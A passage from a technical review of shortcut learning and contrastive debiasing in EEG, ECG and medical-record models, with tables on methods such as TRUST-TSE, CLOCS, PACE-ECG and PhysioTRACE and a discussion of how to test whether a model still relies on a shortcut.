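| From another part of the same trial | 86.6% | 12.0 dB |
| From a different trial, in training and testing | 86.8% | 12.3 dB |

The first replacement leaves open one legitimate explanation. Listeners attend to the same ear for a whole trial, so the network might have used a lasting sign of attention to that side. The last row is harder to explain this way, because the network did just as well with EEG from a trial with different speech. It had apparently learned to recognise each trial and memorised which voice to extract.

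Reweighting could not correct this shortcut because, as in the COVID-19 collections, the training data contain no bias-conflicting samples.

### Negatives from the attended speaker

The team's remedy, TRUST-TSE, first trains the EEG encoder with a contrastive loss and then trains a separate network to extract the voice. In the first stage, the anchor is an EEG segment, and the positive is the attended speech that the listener heard at that moment. The negatives are other stretches of speech by the same speaker in the same trial. The loss is InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.07. It compares an EEG segment *z* with a speech segment *a* by averaging their cosine similarity over *T* moments:

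$$s(z,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_t\cdot a_t .$$

This choice of negatives makes trial identity useless for the contrastive task. Suppose there are 15 negatives and the encoders recognise only the trial and the speaker. If the negatives come from the ignored speaker, the encoders can give the positive a similarity of 1 and every negative −1, which makes the loss practically zero. If all 16 candidates come from the attended speaker, these encoders cannot distinguish them, and the loss is ln 16 = 2.77, the same as guessing. The encoders can reduce it only by learning how the EEG follows the speech from moment to moment. FSCL and Correct-N-Contrast choose their negatives on the same principle.

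In the second stage, the EEG encoder stays frozen while an extraction network learns to use its output. Some EEG segments match the ignored voice better than the attended one, perhaps because of noise or wandering attention. The method therefore computes a weight from the difference between the two similarities:

$$w=\tanh\bigl(5\,[\,s(z,a_{\text{att}})-s(z,a_{\text{ign}})\,]\bigr).$$

If the difference is 0.1, the weight is 0.46, and the network learns to extract the attended voice. If the difference is −0.1, the network learns with equal strength to extract the ignored voice. This teaches the network to follow the EEG, even though the goal is to extract the attended voice. About 26% of the KUL training segments have a negative weight.

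Shin and colleagues also tested the method on the DTU dataset, in which 18 people listened to Danish speech in 60 trials of 50 seconds. The table shows results on five-second segments from unseen trials. M3ANet is another recent network that learns the whole task in one stage.

| Method | KUL, selection accuracy | KUL, SI-SDR | DTU, selection accuracy | DTU, SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroHeed | 37.6% | −12.1 dB | 55.8% | 0.1 dB |
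| M3ANet | 48.4% | −0.2 dB | 50.2% | −0.6 dB |
| TRUST-TSE | 62.3% | 0.3 dB | 70.4% | 4.9 dB |

TRUST-TSE still chooses the wrong speaker in 38% of KUL segments and 30% of DTU segments. When it chooses correctly, the SI-SDR is 15.2 dB on KUL and 19.2 dB on DTU, so most of the remaining difficulty is in decoding attention from the EEG. Ten-second segments raise accuracy to 65.1% on KUL and 74.8% on DTU, but a hearing aid that needs ten seconds of EEG would react slowly when its wearer turns to another speaker.

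TRUST-TSE gave different results on the tests that had exposed the shortcut. A probe identified the trial with only 16.3% accuracy. When the EEG came from another part of the same trial, selection accuracy fell to 45.0% on KUL and 49.5% on DTU. The method therefore needs EEG that matches the speech in time. On people absent from training, accuracy was 64.3% on KUL and 67.2% on DTU. However, the new KUL listeners heard the same stories as the training listeners, so only the EEG was new.

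Comparing different negatives isolates the effect of one part of the remedy. A segment counts as correct if, before any extraction, its EEG representation is closer to the attended speech than to the ignored speech. The ± values are standard deviations between runs.

| Source of negatives | KUL | DTU |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored speaker | 39.6% ± 15.0 | 64.6% ± 1.4 |
| All other segments in the batch | 64.1% ± 7.8 | 70.8% ± 1.1 |
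| Attended speaker, same trial | 65.6% ± 2.1 | 71.6% ± 0.9 |

Negatives from the attended speaker are much better than negatives from the ignored one, but only slightly better on average than ordinary negatives from the batch. Their clearest advantage is stability on KUL, although with two-second KUL segments ordinary negatives averaged higher, 64.2% against 59.6%. An older linear method, which reconstructs the loudness of the attended speech from the EEG, reached 61.0% on KUL and 64.5% on DTU. The contrastive encoder improves on it by about five points on KUL and seven on DTU.

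The second stage can undo the benefit of the first. When the extraction loss also updated the EEG encoder, selection accuracy fell from 62.3% to 54.7% on KUL and from 70.4% to 59.7% on DTU. Discarding the segments with negative weights reduced it to 42.7% on KUL.

### Within-subject negatives and adversarial training

The same approach can reduce an encoder's dependence on the person instead of the trial. In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) trained encoders without class labels, using two altered copies of a segment as the positive pair. If the negatives come from many people, the encoder can exclude most of them using features that identify the person. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this.

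The first takes all negatives from the anchor's own recordings, so that recognising the person no longer helps. This is the subject-specific version. The second, the subject-invariant version, keeps the usual negatives and adds an adversary that predicts the person from the representation. If *p* is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct person, the encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{InfoNCE}}-\lambda\log(1-p).$$

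With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.30 when the adversary assigns 90% probability to the correct person. If the adversary guesses at random among 90 training subjects, the penalty is only 0.01, so the encoder gains almost nothing by making the adversary do worse than chance.

They first tested both versions on EEG from people who imagined closing the left fist, the right fist or both fists, or moving both feet. The encoders were trained on data from 90 people, and a linear head then classified the imagined movements of 16 others. The head was trained either on data from the original 90 people only or on 75% of the new people's data, as if each had completed a short calibration. The last column shows how often a probe correctly identified which of the 16 people the EEG came from.

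| Encoder | Movement, no calibration | Movement, with calibration | Person identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 36.3% | 32.9% | 55.9% |
| Standard contrastive training | 49.4% | 46.6% | 88.6% |
| Subject-specific | 49.9% | 46.4% | 68.4% |
| Subject-invariant | 49.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |

The person can be identified from an untrained encoder's output 56% of the time, compared with 6% by guessing, because differences between people are so prominent in EEG. Standard contrastive training makes identification even easier. Both subject-aware versions reduce it, but it remains far above chance.

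Without calibration, the three trained encoders performed almost equally well. Cheng and colleagues suggest that 90 people were enough for the head to learn what varies between individuals. With calibration, the subject-invariant encoder gained about four points. The subject-specific encoder contained less information about identity but gained nothing, so low identification accuracy does not by itself predict better classification. Invariance also helped when few people had labels, as a head trained on the subject-invariant encoder with labels from four people did about as well as a whole network trained on labels from 16.

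The ECG experiments used half-hour recordings from 47 people, with different people in the training and test sets. The tasks were to classify individual heartbeats and the heart's rhythm. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for each class, so the many normal beats do not dominate the result.

| Encoder | Beats, balanced accuracy | Rhythm, balanced accuracy | Person identified (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
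| Standard contrastive training | 66.3% | 49.4% | 84.7% |
| Subject-specific | 65.1% | 46.0% | 81.6% |
| Subject-invariant, λ = 1 | 64.3% | 49.7% | 76.1% |
| Subject-invariant, λ = 0.1 | 68.6% | 51.0% | 79.0% |
| Subject-invariant, λ = 0.01 | 69.8% | 52.3% | 82.9% |
| Subject-invariant, λ = 0.001 | 63.5% | 52.4% | 83.7% |

The best results came with much weaker invariance than in the EEG experiments. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of heart disorders across patients. If most beats of a rare type come from two people, an encoder that removes information identifying those people will also tend to remove information about the beat type. The evidence is tentative because the standard deviation between runs, four to eight points for beats and three to six for rhythm, is as large as most of the differences in the table.

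### Same-patient positives

In the EEG tasks, attention and imagined movement change while the person stays the same, so identity is at best irrelevant to the label. But a diagnosis often applies to every segment of a recording, so two segments from one patient can serve as a positive pair. Pulling their representations together preserves the diagnosis and removes momentary noise.

*CLOCS* (Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, 2021) uses this idea in a family of methods for detecting abnormal heart rhythms. One version pairs two neighbouring segments of a recording, assuming that the heart's condition rarely changes within seconds. Another pairs two leads recorded at the same moment, and a third combines both kinds of pairing. All three use other patients as negatives.

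Kiyasseh and colleagues put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They then trained linear heads on frozen encoders, using half the labels. The table gives the AUC on the two datasets also used to train the encoders.

| Positive pair | Chapman | PhysioNet 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two altered copies of one segment (SimCLR) | 0.738 | 0.615 |
| Neighbouring segments | 0.896 | 0.715 |
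| Different leads | 0.870 | 0.596 |
| Different segments and leads | 0.847 | 0.680 |

Pairing neighbouring segments gives the best results on both datasets. Pairing only the leads does worse than SimCLR on PhysioNet 2020, perhaps because some disorders appear in one lead and not in another. The advantage of neighbouring segments over SimCLR shrinks when the whole network trains on the labels. After pretraining on Chapman, for example, pairing neighbouring segments reached 0.830 on PhysioNet 2020, compared with 0.823 for SimCLR and 0.803 for a network without pretraining.

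The encoder also placed segments from the same patient closer together than SimCLR did, and separated them more clearly from other patients' segments. The test patients were new, so the head could not have memorised their diagnoses, and the clusters did not provide a shortcut. If the segments had been split at random, the head could easily have used the clusters to look up each patient's label.

Using all other patients as negatives creates false negatives. Chapman has four rhythm classes, so on average at least a quarter of randomly drawn patients share the anchor's class. The correction by Chuang and colleagues addresses this, but it would not stop the encoder from recognising patients.

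In *Discrepancy-Aware Contrastive Adaptation in Medical Time Series Analysis*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2025) go further by adding a loss that treats segments from the same trial as positives and segments from other trials as negatives. They designed the method to detect heart attacks, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, which do not change between trials. But the loss encourages the encoder to use the trial cues that TRUST-TSE suppresses, so the encoder would be a poor choice for decoding attention.

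### ECGs taken weeks apart

Neighbouring segments of a recording share the patient, the electrode positions and the machine. Recordings from different days vary more, which should make temporary properties less useful for matching them. *PACE-ECG* (Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues, 2026) treats two different ECGs from one patient as a positive pair if they were recorded no more than 60 days apart. The pretraining data contain 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients at one Boston hospital. The method uses at most 200 pairs per patient to keep frequent visitors from dominating.

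Each batch holds 32 pairs, and each anchor's negatives are the 62 ECGs in the other pairs. The encoder also learns to predict seven measurements, such as how long parts of the heartbeat last, and two labels derived from ECG reports and the heart's rhythm. These tasks help it keep medical detail that patient matching alone might discard.

The team then froze the encoder and trained heads to predict death and new heart failure after a heart attack. They tested the heads at the original hospital and, without adaptation, on two outside patient groups in Boston and Atlanta. A control model had the same network, data and extra tasks, but it used two altered copies of one ECG as positives. DeepECG-SSL is a larger pretrained model whose training includes comparing neighbouring segments, as in CLOCS. The table gives AUC.

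| Model | Death: original / Boston / Atlanta | Heart failure: original / Boston / Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient within 60 days | 0.788 / 0.769 / 0.732 | 0.731 / 0.779 / 0.787 |
| Two copies of one ECG | 0.749 / 0.719 / 0.672 | 0.683 / 0.712 / 0.720 |
| DeepECG-SSL | 0.773 / 0.728 / 0.685 | 0.703 / 0.706 / 0.709 |
| No pretraining | 0.747 / 0.650 / 0.659 | 0.651 / 0.619 / 0.668 |

Changing the positive pairs raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.07 on the outside groups. For deaths at the original hospital, the gain was 0.04, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.05. The original hospital is also the weaker test, because the encoder had trained on ECGs from every patient there, though without their later outcomes. The comparison with DeepECG-SSL does not isolate the effect of the choice of pairs, because the two models also differ in size, data and training tasks.

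The outside results suggest that the benefit did not come only from peculiarities of the original hospital, but they do not establish that the encoder learned more about heart disease. Age and sex stay the same between two ECGs taken within 60 days, so they help the encoder match the pair, and they can predict death at any hospital. Cavarra and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not separate stable identity, demographic or acquisition-related characteristics from useful physiology. Comparing the encoder with a model given only age and sex would show how much the ECG representation adds.

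Cavarra and colleagues also did not compare the 60-day limit with other intervals or with unrestricted pairs from the same patient. A shorter interval makes it more likely that the patient's condition has not changed, while a longer one lets electrode placement and temporary illness vary more. Long intervals could be harmful for their task in particular, because an encoder trained to treat ECGs from before and after the onset of heart failure as equivalent would learn to ignore the change.

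### Heartbeat shape, gender and ethnicity

None of these EEG and ECG studies tests BiasCon, FairKL or a similar loss on a recorded attribute such as the device, the hospital or the patient's sex, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the gains on coloured digits and faces extend to physiological signals. Two other studies come closer to attribute debiasing, one with properties of the heartbeat and the other with demographic attributes in hospital records.

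*A Causal Intervention Scheme for Semantic Segmentation of Quasi-periodic Cardiovascular Signals* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers networks that mark where each heartbeat occurs. A network that relies too much on shape can mistake a burst of noise for a beat, and one that relies too much on rhythm can go wrong when the upper and lower chambers of the heart beat independently. Shape and rhythm are both legitimate evidence, so the paper's contrastive method aims to balance them rather than remove one. It alters each separately during training to limit the network's dependence on either. This improved performance by up to 0.41% for locating heartbeats in ECGs and 2.73% for dividing heart sounds into phases.

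Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Debias-CLR*, tried to remove information about gender and ethnicity. They used records of 2,429 hospital stays by 1,200 heart failure patients in Chicago. Other networks had already converted the diagnoses, procedure reports and six vital signs, including blood pressure and pulse, into 2,136 numbers per stay. The method works as follows for gender, and a separate model repeats it for ethnicity:

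1. Select the half of the 2,136 features that are most informative about gender.
2. Compute the average of each selected feature for women and for men.
3. Create a positive for each woman by replacing her selected features with the men's averages, and do the reverse for each man.
4. Use all other samples as negatives and train with the standard contrastive loss.

The positive is meant to represent the same patient with the other gender. In practice, every woman receives the same values for the selected half of her features, so only the other half can distinguish her positive from those of other women. The encoder therefore learns to ignore the selected features, including any medical information in them. The unselected features can still contain weaker traces of gender.

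Agarwal and colleagues measured bias with an association score adapted from tests of word meanings. Let *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> be the representations of the two genders, and *w* range over vectors for 12 clinical categories, such as chronic heart disease. The score is

$$\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A_1}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in A_2}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x\in A_1\cup A_2}\cos(w,x)} .$$

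It runs from −2 to 2, and zero means that the two groups are equally close to the clinical categories on average.

| Attribute and categories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, diagnoses | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gender, procedures | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ethnicity, diagnoses | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ethnicity, procedures | −1.0 | 0.3 |

A lower score is weak evidence that the encoder has lost the attribute. Because the score averages over all 12 categories, a stronger association of women with one disease can cancel a stronger association of men with another. The published algorithm also compares category vectors of 12 numbers with representations of 2,136 numbers, but includes no method for computing a cosine between vectors of different lengths. The scores come from training-set representations, so they do not establish that the reduction holds for new patients.

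The study also tested whether the debiased representations could predict a long hospital stay. After debiasing for gender, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 74.3% to 76.5%, while that of a random forest fell from 76.0% to 73.7%. The pattern for ethnicity was similar. However, a random forest on the original representations scored 76.0% in the gender experiments and 83.6% in the ethnicity experiments, although the task was the same. That gap is larger than any change from debiasing, so it is unclear from these results whether debiasing reduces accuracy.

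Before training, classifiers could identify gender from the selected features with 70.2% accuracy and ethnicity with 86.3%. Agarwal and colleagues do not report the same test on the debiased representations, which would show more directly how much of this information remained. They also do not report separate error rates for women and men, or for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, which would be a more direct test of whether the predictions had become fairer.

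## Testing whether a model has stopped using the shortcut

A debiased model can pass a test because it no longer uses the biased attribute, or because the test cannot detect that it still does. Researchers use four main kinds of test, which measure different things.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Few errors in every labelled group | Attributes that nobody labelled |
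| Transfer to a new site | Accuracy survives that change of site | Shortcuts that work at both sites |
| Probing for the attribute | The probe cannot read the attribute | Information that this type of probe cannot read |
| Changing the attribute, or its association with the label | Predictions do not depend on that attribute under the tested change | Other attributes and other changes |

### Margin of error for a small group

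The group with the lowest accuracy is often also one of the smallest, so its score is imprecise. If a model classifies a share *A* of *n* independent test samples correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

For 90% accuracy on 100 samples, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The table gives 95% intervals by the Wilson method, which works better for small samples.

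| Test samples in the group | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 400 | 360 (90%) | 86.7% to 92.6% |
| 1,600 | 1,440 (90%) | 88.4% to 91.4% |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and last-layer retraining reached 92.9%. Telling these scores apart would take about 2,500 test images in the worst group if the two models made independent errors. Fewer are enough when both models classify the same images, because the models share many errors and only the images they disagree on affect the comparison. These counts don't include the added uncertainty from differences between training runs.

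Reporting the lowest of several scores also biases the result downward. If a model is truly 90% accurate on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test samples, its lowest score will average about 87%. With 16 such groups, it will average about 85%.

The formula assumes independent samples, but physiological datasets often contain thousands of segments from a few people. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) tested EEG encoders on 15,312 trials from only four people. Resampling whole people instead of single trials made their uncertainty intervals 14 to 31 times wider. With the wider intervals, they could distinguish nine of the 28 pairs of encoders, instead of the 27 they would have distinguished by treating trials as independent. An interval 20 times wider corresponds to 400 times fewer independent samples, or about 38 instead of 15,312.

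### Model selection with attribute labels

Many methods described as needing no attribute labels do without them only in the training set. Correct-N-Contrast and JTT, for example, both need a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Someone who does not know the attribute cannot compute worst-group accuracy and usually uses average accuracy instead.

Choosing a model by its average accuracy tends to favor the biased one. The table applies this rule to the published results of Zhang and colleagues, as if someone had to choose between ERM and Correct-N-Contrast without group labels.

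| Dataset | Choice by average accuracy | Its worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy of Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.6% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | 47.7% | 88.8% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 58.6% | 68.9% |

The choice would lower accuracy on the worst groups by 26, 41 and 10 points. The same problem affects the choice of settings within a method. JTT with an error weight of λ = 1 is ordinary training, so a search by average accuracy will tend towards that setting. On the coloured digits, selecting by average accuracy would give the right model, because the test images have random colours. But building a validation set in which colour no longer predicts the digit requires knowing that colour is the problem.

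Labels in the validation set may matter more than labels in the training set. Correct-N-Contrast averaged 0.9 points below Group DRO when it used its pseudo-labels, and 0.9 points above when Zhang and colleagues gave it the true training labels. The true training labels therefore added about two points, far less than the losses in the table.

Choosing the setting with the highest validation score also makes that score too high an estimate of accuracy. If ten settings are equally good and each validation score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will exceed the true accuracy by about 4.6 points on average. A separate test set removes this error, but it also needs attribute labels.

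Rules that a computer can evaluate may replace some of the manual labels. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposes rules about the wording of comments, and statistical tests select those associated with toxicity. Ten rules passed these tests on CivilComments, and they recovered six of the eight annotated identities without using the identity labels. Retraining the last layer of BERT, a common text network, on groups defined by nine of these rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. With another debiasing method, the more complex rules gave only 66.0%, while groups based on single words gave 69.3%. Measuring any of these scores still required the annotated identities.

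### Readability and reliance

An attribute is readable if a probe can predict it from the representation, and a classification head relies on the attribute if it uses it to classify. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *b* for the bird and *s* for the background, each +1 or −1. One head computes the score 2.20*b* + 2.94*s*, and another computes 2.20*b*. A probe identifies the background perfectly in both cases, because the representation is the same, but only the first head relies on it. Last-layer retraining makes use of this difference by changing only the head.

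A linear probe can fail to detect the background even when the representation encodes it. For example, if the background equals the product of two numbers in the representation, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but a nonlinear classifier could recover the background exactly. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable check for a linear head on a frozen encoder, but not for a network that someone will train further.

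A probe can also predict the attribute from class information, just as an adversary can predict the background from the type of bird. A fairer test is to run the probe within each class, or to compare it with a probe that receives only the class label.

To establish that a model relies on a shortcut, an experiment has to change the shortcut attribute, or its association with the label, and observe the predictions. Testing the model at another hospital is not enough, because the patients and labels may also differ there, and the shortcut may work at both hospitals, as with the COVID-19 models.

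### Editing the attribute out of the input

The most direct intervention changes the attribute in a single input, as in the experiments that moved side markers between X-rays or gave a network EEG from the wrong moment. *UNMASK* automates this for text. In MultiNLI, for instance, the word "never" is associated with contradictions (odds ratio 2.86). One language model rewrites sentences to remove such a pattern while keeping their logical relation. A program then checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if removing it significantly lowers the predicted probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

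BERT used nine of ten patterns that were associated with labels in the dataset, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A pattern's strong association with a label is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it.

These edits can introduce errors. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of the sentence. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. An unchanged prediction can also be misleading, since removing one positive word from a film review may have no effect because the rest of the review is still positive.

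### The four steps of PhysioTRACE

PhysioTRACE changes how much each combination of attribute and diagnosis counts in the test, rather than editing inputs. The attribute is acquisition provenance, such as the recording device or the EEG reference. Mussabayeva and colleagues freeze an encoder and fit two linear heads to the same training representations. The exposed head learns from data in which provenance correlates with diagnosis. The control head learns from the same data, weighted to make the two independent. Both heads then stay fixed through four steps.

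**1. Measure readability.** A linear probe predicts the provenance *u*<sub>i</sub> of each test recording from its representation *h*<sub>i</sub>. The score is

$$\text{LPI}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(u_i\mid h_i)}{q_0(u_i)},$$

where *N* is the number of test recordings, *q* is the probability that the probe gives to the true provenance, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of that provenance in the training data. LPI stands for Linear Provenance Information. It is zero for a probe that does no better than these shares, and 1.585 bits for a perfect probe with three equally common options.

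**2. Reverse the association.** Each test recording receives a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(y_i,u_i)}{\hat p(y_i,u_i)},$$

where *p̂* is the share of its combination of diagnosis *y*<sub>i</sub> and provenance in the test data, and π is the share wanted. One set of weights reproduces the training association (aligned), another removes it (independent) and a third inverts it (reversed). The overall shares of each diagnosis and each provenance stay the same. If *A* is the weighted AUC, excess vulnerability is

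$$G=\bigl(A_{\text{aligned}}-A_{\text{reversed}}\bigr)_{\text{exposed}}-\bigl(A_{\text{aligned}}-A_{\text{reversed}}\bigr)_{\text{control}} .$$

*G* is how much more AUC the exposed head loses than the control head when the association reverses. The recordings, labels and representations are identical under every weighting, so a general difference between hospitals cannot cause the loss. If *G* is below a threshold set in advance, or its 95% interval includes zero, the verdict is no reliance on the shortcut.

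**3. Remove a localised component.** The method finds the directions in the representation that carry provenance, using training data only, and projects them out:

$$T(h)=h-W^{\dagger}UU^{\top}W(h-\mu).$$

Here the columns of *U* are the directions to remove, and μ is the mean of the data used to find them. *W* rescales the representation so that every direction has equal variance, and *W*<sup>†</sup> reverses the rescaling. The rest of the representation stays unchanged.

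**4. Verify the removal.** Removing information at random could also weaken a shortcut, so the method repeatedly removes the same number of random directions, taking away the same share of the variance each time. The localised removal passes only if it lowers *G* more than every random removal does, and if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in ordinary AUC is no worse than the loss agreed in advance.

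Step 2 works only if the test data contain every combination of diagnosis and source, because weighting cannot create a missing combination. This test therefore could not be used on the COVID-19 collections with one source per diagnosis.

### Results on paired EEG

EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference, and software can recompute the same recording with a different reference. Mussabayeva and colleagues used the task of distinguishing normal from abnormal clinical recordings in the NMT dataset. They used three versions of the recordings, with the average of the electrodes, the electrode at the top of the head (Cz) or the linked ears as the reference. The brain activity and diagnosis are the same in all three.

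The shortcut pairs one reference with abnormal recordings. In the exposed head's training data, 60% of the abnormal recordings and about 7% of the normal ones had that reference. The test reproduces this imbalance by giving each abnormal recording with that reference a weight of about 1.8 and each normal one a weight of about 0.2. The reversed test swaps these weights.

The table shows the predicted probability of abnormality for one normal recording at each step of the test. The shortcut is the average reference.

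| Reference | Control head | Exposed head | Exposed head after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.356 | 0.759 | 0.423 |
| Cz | 0.335 | 0.140 | 0.342 |
| Linked ears | 0.316 | 0.185 | 0.316 |

The exposed head classifies the recording as abnormal only when it has the shortcut reference. For this encoder, a probe identified the reference with 93.3% accuracy, or 1.31 bits. Averaged over the three possible shortcut references, the exposed head's AUC on all 185 test recordings fell from 0.828 with aligned weights to 0.599 with reversed weights, while the control head's stayed at 0.768. Excess vulnerability was 0.228.

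To find the directions to remove, the method subtracts each recording's average over its three versions, then averages the remainders for each reference. The three resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions reduced *G* to −0.002, whereas ten random removals left it between 0.221 and 0.231.

The results were similar for ten encoders, five trained only on the diagnosis and five that also learned to reconstruct masked parts of the signal. Average excess vulnerability was 0.197 in the first group and 0.225 in the second, and fell to about zero in both after the removal. Ordinary AUC, measured with separate heads for each reference, hardly changed.

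A conventional transfer test misses this shortcut because each of those separate heads trains on recordings with a single reference, so the reference is constant and cannot predict the diagnosis. Good transfer between references is therefore weak evidence about whether a head trained on a biased mixture uses the shortcut.

This experiment confirms that the procedure can find a known shortcut under favourable conditions. The researchers had matching versions of every recording and had chosen the association themselves. All ten encoders share one small architecture, and although the training and test sets contain different recordings, some patients may appear in both.

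### Results on ECG devices

Hospital data rarely include the same heartbeat recorded on two machines. For the harder test, Mussabayeva and colleagues used 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients in PTB-XL, a public collection. The ECGs came from two devices at one site, and 82% of those from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. Without matched recordings, the method first subtracts the average representation of each diagnosis, then fits a probe to identify the device and removes the single direction that the probe uses. No patient appears in both the training and the test data.

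The tests used two frozen encoders. ECGFounder uses all 12 ECG leads, while CLEF-Small uses one lead and was trained contrastively. A further test applied ECGFounder to data from two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated (odds ratio 1.04). The table also includes the EEG results.

| Test | *G* before | *G* after | Change in ordinary AUC (lower 95% limit) | Tolerated loss | Verdict |
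|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, diagnosis only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 (−0.004) | 0.02 | removal accepted |
| EEG, with reconstruction | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 (−0.001) | 0.02 | removal accepted |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 (−0.006) | 0.01 | removal accepted |
| ECGFounder, weak association | 0.00007 | – | – | 0.01 | no reliance |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 (−0.044) | 0.01 | removal refused |

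For ECGFounder, the removal eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability and lowered ordinary AUC by only 0.004. A new probe could still identify the device within each diagnosis slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59, down from 0.96 before the removal). The result for the weakly associated pair shows that reweighting alone does not produce an apparent shortcut.

For CLEF-Small, the removal reduced *G* by 63%, more than any of the 100 random removals, but AUC fell by 0.039, almost four times the tolerated loss. The removed direction evidently contained information about the heart as well as the device. Afterwards, both heads scored higher with the reversed association than with the aligned one, so the removal had not simply taken out the device information. A method that always erased the readable device direction would have made this removal despite the loss in AUC.

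The two devices were also used at different times and for different patients, so the test detects reliance on all these differences together rather than on the hardware alone. A head given only age, sex and recording year had an excess vulnerability of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's and much higher than ECGFounder's. Among ECGs from 1990 to 1999, when both devices were in use, ECGFounder's *G* fell to 0.014, only 0.004 more than that of the head given only age, sex and year.

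Whether a model is judged to rely on the shortcut also depends on which ECGs are included. Among 3,147 ECGs whose diagnoses a person had checked, *G* was 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small. Both are below the 0.01 threshold for reliance, although the smallest combination of device and diagnosis had only seven ECGs in one test fold.

*G* is a difference between two heads, so it leaves out any weakness they share. ECGFounder's exposed head lost 0.065 AUC when the association reversed, and its control head lost 0.041. Removing the device direction made the control head's scores almost constant too, which suggests that the control had also used part of the removed component. A low *G* therefore means that training under the association did little additional harm, but the head may still be sensitive to the device.

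When a removal passes the test, the result applies only to the tested association and one linear component. A nonlinear head might still recover the information, and a different change at a new hospital could expose another shortcut.

### Why readability and transfer disagree

If readable provenance were a good measure of risk, encoders with higher LPI would transfer less well. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared LPI with transfer on EEG responses to flashing letters, recorded with three combinations of patients and equipment, and on PTB-XL ECGs from three sites. The table shows some of the results. "Diagnosis or response only" means ordinary supervised training, and CBraMod and MERL are large pretrained encoders.

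| Data and encoder | LPI, bits | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, diagnosis or response only | 0.485 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| EEG, SupCon | 0.361 | 0.815 | 0.809 |
| EEG, masked reconstruction | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.628 |
| EEG, CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.603 | 0.547 |
| ECG, diagnosis or response only | 0.034 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| ECG, SupCon | 0.022 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| ECG, masked reconstruction | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.706 |
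| ECG, MERL | 0.342 | 0.892 | 0.874 |

On EEG, the encoders whose representations make a recording's source easiest to identify transfer poorly. On ECG, MERL makes the source easiest to identify but transfers well, while the encoder that makes it hardest to identify transfers worst.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring transfer by accuracy in other groups. The masked-reconstruction encoder scores 0.188 below ordinary supervised training on other groups in both datasets, but it already scores 0.125 lower on EEG and 0.178 lower on ECG when the group stays the same. Most of its poor transfer therefore reflects weak features for the task, whether or not it encodes provenance. MERL is the opposite case, where site information is easy to read but a head can still classify well without depending on it. The EEG comparison is also imprecise because it has only four test subjects.

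Readability did not predict reliance either. Within each diagnosis, a probe identified the ECG device better from ECGFounder (AUC 0.96) than from CLEF-Small (0.90), yet CLEF-Small had 2.6 times the excess vulnerability. The reliance test did not include SupCon, so these results cover only its readability and transfer.

### ShortKit-ML and chest X-ray representations

Fairness studies of medical images typically compare a model's predictions between groups of patients. To examine the representation itself, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, collected more than 20 detection methods in one software package and compared 13 that need only representations and labels. They define a possible shortcut by the condition

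$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0,$$

where *I* is mutual information, *E* the representation, *A* the sensitive attribute and *Y* the diagnosis. The condition holds if the representation contains information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis gives away. The detectors include probes, clustering and comparisons of predictions between groups, and the package counts how many raise an alarm.

Three of the detectors detected a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none, so Cajas and colleagues also give counts that exclude those three. The table covers two collections of chest X-rays and the CelebA faces, with ranges over several encoders for the X-rays.

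| Data and attribute | Alarms, all 13 detectors | Alarms, remaining 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert, age or race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age or race | 5 | 2–3 |
| CelebA, gender | 10 | 7 |

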